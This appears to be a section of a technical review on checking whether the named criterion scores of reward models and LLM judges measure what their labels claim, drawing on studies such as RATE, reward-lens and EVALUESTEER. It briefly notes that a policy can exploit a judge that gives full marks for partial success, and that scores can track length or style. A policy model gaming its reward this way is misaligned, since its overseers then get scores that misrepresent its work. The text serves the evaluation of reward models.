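Wang, Xiong and colleagues built ArmoRM on a frozen copy of FsfairX, and ArmoRM's heads take FsfairX's internal state as input. A classifier trained on the same internal state, using about 13,000 labelled responses, could tell correct responses from incorrect ones 69.8% of the time. With "partially correct" as a third label, accuracy fell to 44.9%. ArmoRM's correctness head is therefore unlikely to have much more information about correctness, at least as HelpSteer defines it.

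The high figures for complexity probably mean little. Several quite different models score exactly 90.9% on complexity and 82.2% on verbosity, which suggests their classifiers always gave the most common label. No model ranked near the top on all six criteria.

Huo and colleagues also trained ten reward models on between 50,000 and 400,000 preference pairs and used each one to train a policy. For every criterion, the reward model's accuracy on the hard version correlated above 0.8 with the policy's win rate on that criterion. However, more training data may have improved results on all the criteria together, so the correlations don't show that a reward model's accuracy on coherence, for example, made its policy more coherent.

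Another method measures how close the reward model's internal state for a response is to the typical states for each criterion. Huo and colleagues interpret a small distance as a sign that the reward relies on that criterion. For example, a question about pipe bombs is close to the typical states for harmlessness. But a small distance shows only that the states are similar, and the reward could still depend on something else. The distances were useful for filtering responses during training. Leaving out responses far from all the typical states raised the policy's win rate from 57.3% to 62.5%, while leaving out the same number at random lowered it to 54.3%.

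### When the information never reaches the score

A model's scores don't always reflect all the information inside it. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had two judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, rate news summaries on four criteria. They compared the scores with expert ratings using Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for systematic disagreement. The last two columns show results for simple classifiers trained on a few dozen features of each judge's internal state.

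| Criterion | Gemma's score | Qwen's score | Classifier on Gemma | Classifier on Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.500 | 0.590 | 0.681 | 0.683 |
| Consistency | 0.639 | 0.532 | 0.557 | 0.694 |
| Fluency | −0.419 | −0.106 | 0.558 | 0.600 |
| Relevance | 0.480 | 0.521 | 0.538 | 0.592 |

Both judges did worse than chance on fluency. Haldar and colleagues think their rubric may be partly to blame, because it asked for text without formatting problems and all the summaries were in lower case. If so, the "fluency" score was largely measuring capitalization. Crowd workers' fluency ratings also disagreed with the experts', with an α of −0.39, so people can make similar mistakes.

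The classifiers had an advantage because they learned from 1,280 expert ratings and the judges had none. Fitting the judges' scores to the expert ratings narrowed the difference but didn't remove it.

The judges also kept the criteria more separate internally than one might guess from their correlated scores. Haldar and colleagues split the data in half and, in each half, identified the internal features that distinguished good summaries from bad ones on each criterion. The feature sets from the two halves had an average overlap of 0.86 in Gemma and 0.83 in Qwen for the same criterion, compared with 0.62 and 0.40 for different criteria. These overlaps do not prove that the judges use the features when they choose a score.

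### Attribution and cause inside a reward model

In April 2026 *reward-lens* made a more direct comparison between ArmoRM, which has named criteria, and a Skywork model that gives a single score. It examined both 8-billion-parameter models on about 695 preference pairs from RewardBench, grouped under helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity.

Each group's direction is the average difference between the internal states of its better and worse responses. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. ArmoRM's cosines ranged from 0.341 to 0.954 and Skywork's from 0.534 to 0.917. So some of ArmoRM's directions were further apart than any of Skywork's, but at least two were almost identical.

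The network has 64 components that add to its internal state, two in each of 32 layers. *reward-lens* listed the ten that contributed most to the reward in each group. Any two of ArmoRM's lists shared six to eight components, while any two of Skywork's shared nine or ten. This is consistent with ArmoRM handling different qualities more separately than Skywork does. But the analysis can't confirm what any named score measures, because the four directions are not ArmoRM's 19 outputs and the component analysis replaced the gate with a plain average of those outputs.

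The reward can be split exactly into one contribution per model component, just as a total score can be split into criteria. *reward-lens* compared these contributions with the effects of patching, which replaces a component's activity on the better response with its activity on the worse one and measures how much the reward changes. Components with larger contributions did not tend to have larger effects. The average rank correlation between the two was −0.027 on ArmoRM and −0.256 on Skywork.

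An exact breakdown of a reward into component contributions can be a poor guide to which components would change the reward if patched. On one Skywork pair, a component in the last layer had the largest contribution, 5.60, but patching it had almost no effect. Patching a component in the first layer changed the reward by 30.31. Later layers can compensate for one another, but they all depend on the first layer.

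For each model, these correlations come from three preference pairs, one per quality. ArmoRM's values were −0.282, 0.125 and 0.075, so their near-zero average is weak evidence about the model in general. The library's built-in tests for biases such as length and confidence use only one to three pairs each, while *reward-lens* recommends at least 30.

### Whether stating a preference controls the choice

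Some reward models take the criterion as text, but the text may not determine what they score. EVALUESTEER, a benchmark by Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), tests whether it does by giving the model a profile of a user and having it choose the response that suits that user. Each profile describes the user's values, such as the importance of religion, and preferred style: long or short, easy or hard to read, confident or hesitant, warm or cold.

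Ghate and colleagues tested four judges (GPT-4.1-Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) and two trained Skywork reward models. With only the relevant facts about the user, the best models chose correctly more than 99% of the time. With the full profile, which includes about 200 statements about values, none exceeded 75%. The 99% figure is high partly because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 had answered perfectly under those conditions.

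When one response matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style, with no instruction about which mattered more, the models chose the style-matching response more often, by an average of 33 percentage points. The gap was largest for one of the Skywork models, at 46.6 points. The models still significantly preferred style when the profile contained only four statements of each kind, so the long list of values was not the only cause.

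The benchmark's 165,888 comparisons all come from 24 conversations, combined with 288 user profiles, four styles and six kinds of pair. It tests only the overall choice, since none of the six models returned separate criterion scores. Still, it shows that models do not always judge by a criterion stated in the prompt.

### Editing one quality at a time

The most direct check on a criterion score is to change one quality of a response and see which scores move. These are invented results for a model with three criteria:

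| Edit | Correctness score | Coherence score | Verbosity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a wrong date | +0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shuffle the sentences | −0.02 | −0.15 | 0.00 |
| Add padding | +0.09 | −0.03 | +0.25 |

The coherence and verbosity scores behave as their names suggest. The correctness score's name is misleading, because the score barely changes when a factual error is corrected and rises when the answer gets longer.

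Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, used edits like these to explain overall preferences. For each pair of responses, GPT-4o made the preferred one worse, or the other one better, on each of 15 qualities, and the researchers recorded which edits reversed the reward model's choice. In one example about school exams, making the preferred answer vague lowered its reward but didn't reverse the choice, while making it encourage cheating did. They tested three small single-score models, but they note that models with separate scores need explaining too, because the scores don't show why the model gave them.

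In practice, it is hard to change only one feature of a text. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to rewrite a film review full of typos so that it no longer began with a vowel. The reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6, but only because GPT-4o had also fixed the typos. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the reward stayed at −5.6.

Their remedy is to compare the first rewrite with the second and ignore the original. For a response y that starts with the quality, the effect is

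R(y without the quality, then with it again) − R(y without the quality)

Both versions have been through the rewriter, so the unintended changes it makes should cancel out. Such changes affect ArmoRM's rewards too. After GPT-4o reversed the sentiment of a set of responses and then reversed it back, the rewards did not return to their original distribution.

Simply comparing responses that had a quality with others that lacked it gave much larger estimates of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did, across several leading reward models. Some of what looks like a bias towards length may therefore come from other differences between long and short answers.

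RATE assumes that the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions. This is doubtful for helpfulness, because making an answer more helpful often lengthens it and making it less helpful often shortens it. RATE measured only total rewards, but a developer could apply the same procedure to each criterion score. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

An edit that should lower a score sometimes barely changes it. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024), edits that damaged coherence or informativeness changed an older judge's scores by less than 0.2, although people thought the edits should matter. But the human annotators also overlooked repetition when rating fluency, despite explicit instructions to count it.

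### Comparing scores with new human labels

Editing a response shows what changes its score, but to check whether people would agree with the score, a developer needs human labels for the kind of responses the policy writes now. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) is a good example of such a check. Three psychologists, who did not know the judge's scores, applied the same rubrics to 100 records of agents at work. Across 1,080 criteria, their scores matched the judge's exactly 91.8% of the time. In the most common disagreement, the psychologists gave 1 point out of 2 and the judge gave 2.

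The direction of the errors matters because a policy can exploit a judge that gives full marks for partial success. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) therefore recommends reporting how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects responses on each line of a checklist. It also warns against using a reliability statistic to measure the judge's quality, because the statistic depends partly on which responses the judge scored. *Autorubric* (2026) notes that a measure can be reliable without being valid. For example, a judge that always mistook length for correctness would give consistent scores that did not measure correctness.

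Results from one field or criterion are weak evidence about another. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collected 13 studies that reported correlations between judges and medical experts. The correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69, and the lowest were mostly for open-ended counselling and for clinical texts rated on several criteria. A judge can also correlate highly with experts and still be consistently too generous, which would matter for a veto with a fixed threshold.

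To justify its name, a score should match the human labels for its own criterion, and match them better than it matches the labels for other criteria. HelpSteer2 is a poor test of this for correctness and helpfulness, because its human ratings of the two are almost interchangeable. A developer would need to collect responses on which the two ratings differ, such as an accurate and complete answer that is far too technical for the person who asked.

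### Varying the weights

A developer can also recalculate the totals with other weights, which takes no new scoring. If A leads B by D in total and by dᵢ on criterion i, the ranking flips once the weight on that criterion has changed by more than

Δwᵢ = −D / dᵢ

In the NVIDIA example, A's reward is 0.497 higher than B's. B scores one point higher on verbosity, so the verbosity weight would have to rise from −0.33 to about 0.17 to make the rewards equal. A would therefore still have the higher reward if verbosity were not penalized. A scores half a point higher on correctness, so the correctness weight would have to fall from 0.74 to about −0.25 to make the rewards equal. No sensible change to that weight alone would alter the result, since a negative weight would penalize correctness.

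Repeating this over a few thousand pairs shows how often the weights decide the ranking. For ArmoRM, one could set the weight on code complexity to zero for prompts unrelated to code, rescale the other weights, and count how many rankings flip. If hardly any did, the strange weight would be harmless but would explain very little about ArmoRM's choices. If many did, someone would need to find out what the code-complexity score measures in ordinary prose.

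This check can't detect a misleading criterion name because mislabelled scores flip exactly as often as correctly labelled ones. It has to be used with edits or human labels.

### Whether a breakdown helps people find faults

One argument for splitting the score is that people will spot problems they would miss in a single number. No published user study seems to have tested this for reward models. *iRULER* (2026) compared rubric-based feedback with other kinds of feedback for people revising essays, which is a different task from finding faults in a scorer.

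The nearest evidence is discouraging. In an experiment in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI gave contractors 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct. They had a written critique of each solution but could not run the code. The critiques "struggled to help humans identify the correct solution". A written critique contains far more detail than five scores, though it may also be more persuasive when wrong.

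Researchers could fairly easily test whether criterion scores help people find faults in a reward model. They could build a model with a known fault, such as a correctness score that rises with response length, and show some people only the total scores and others the full breakdown. The breakdown might help, or a plausible label might lead people to trust the faulty score.
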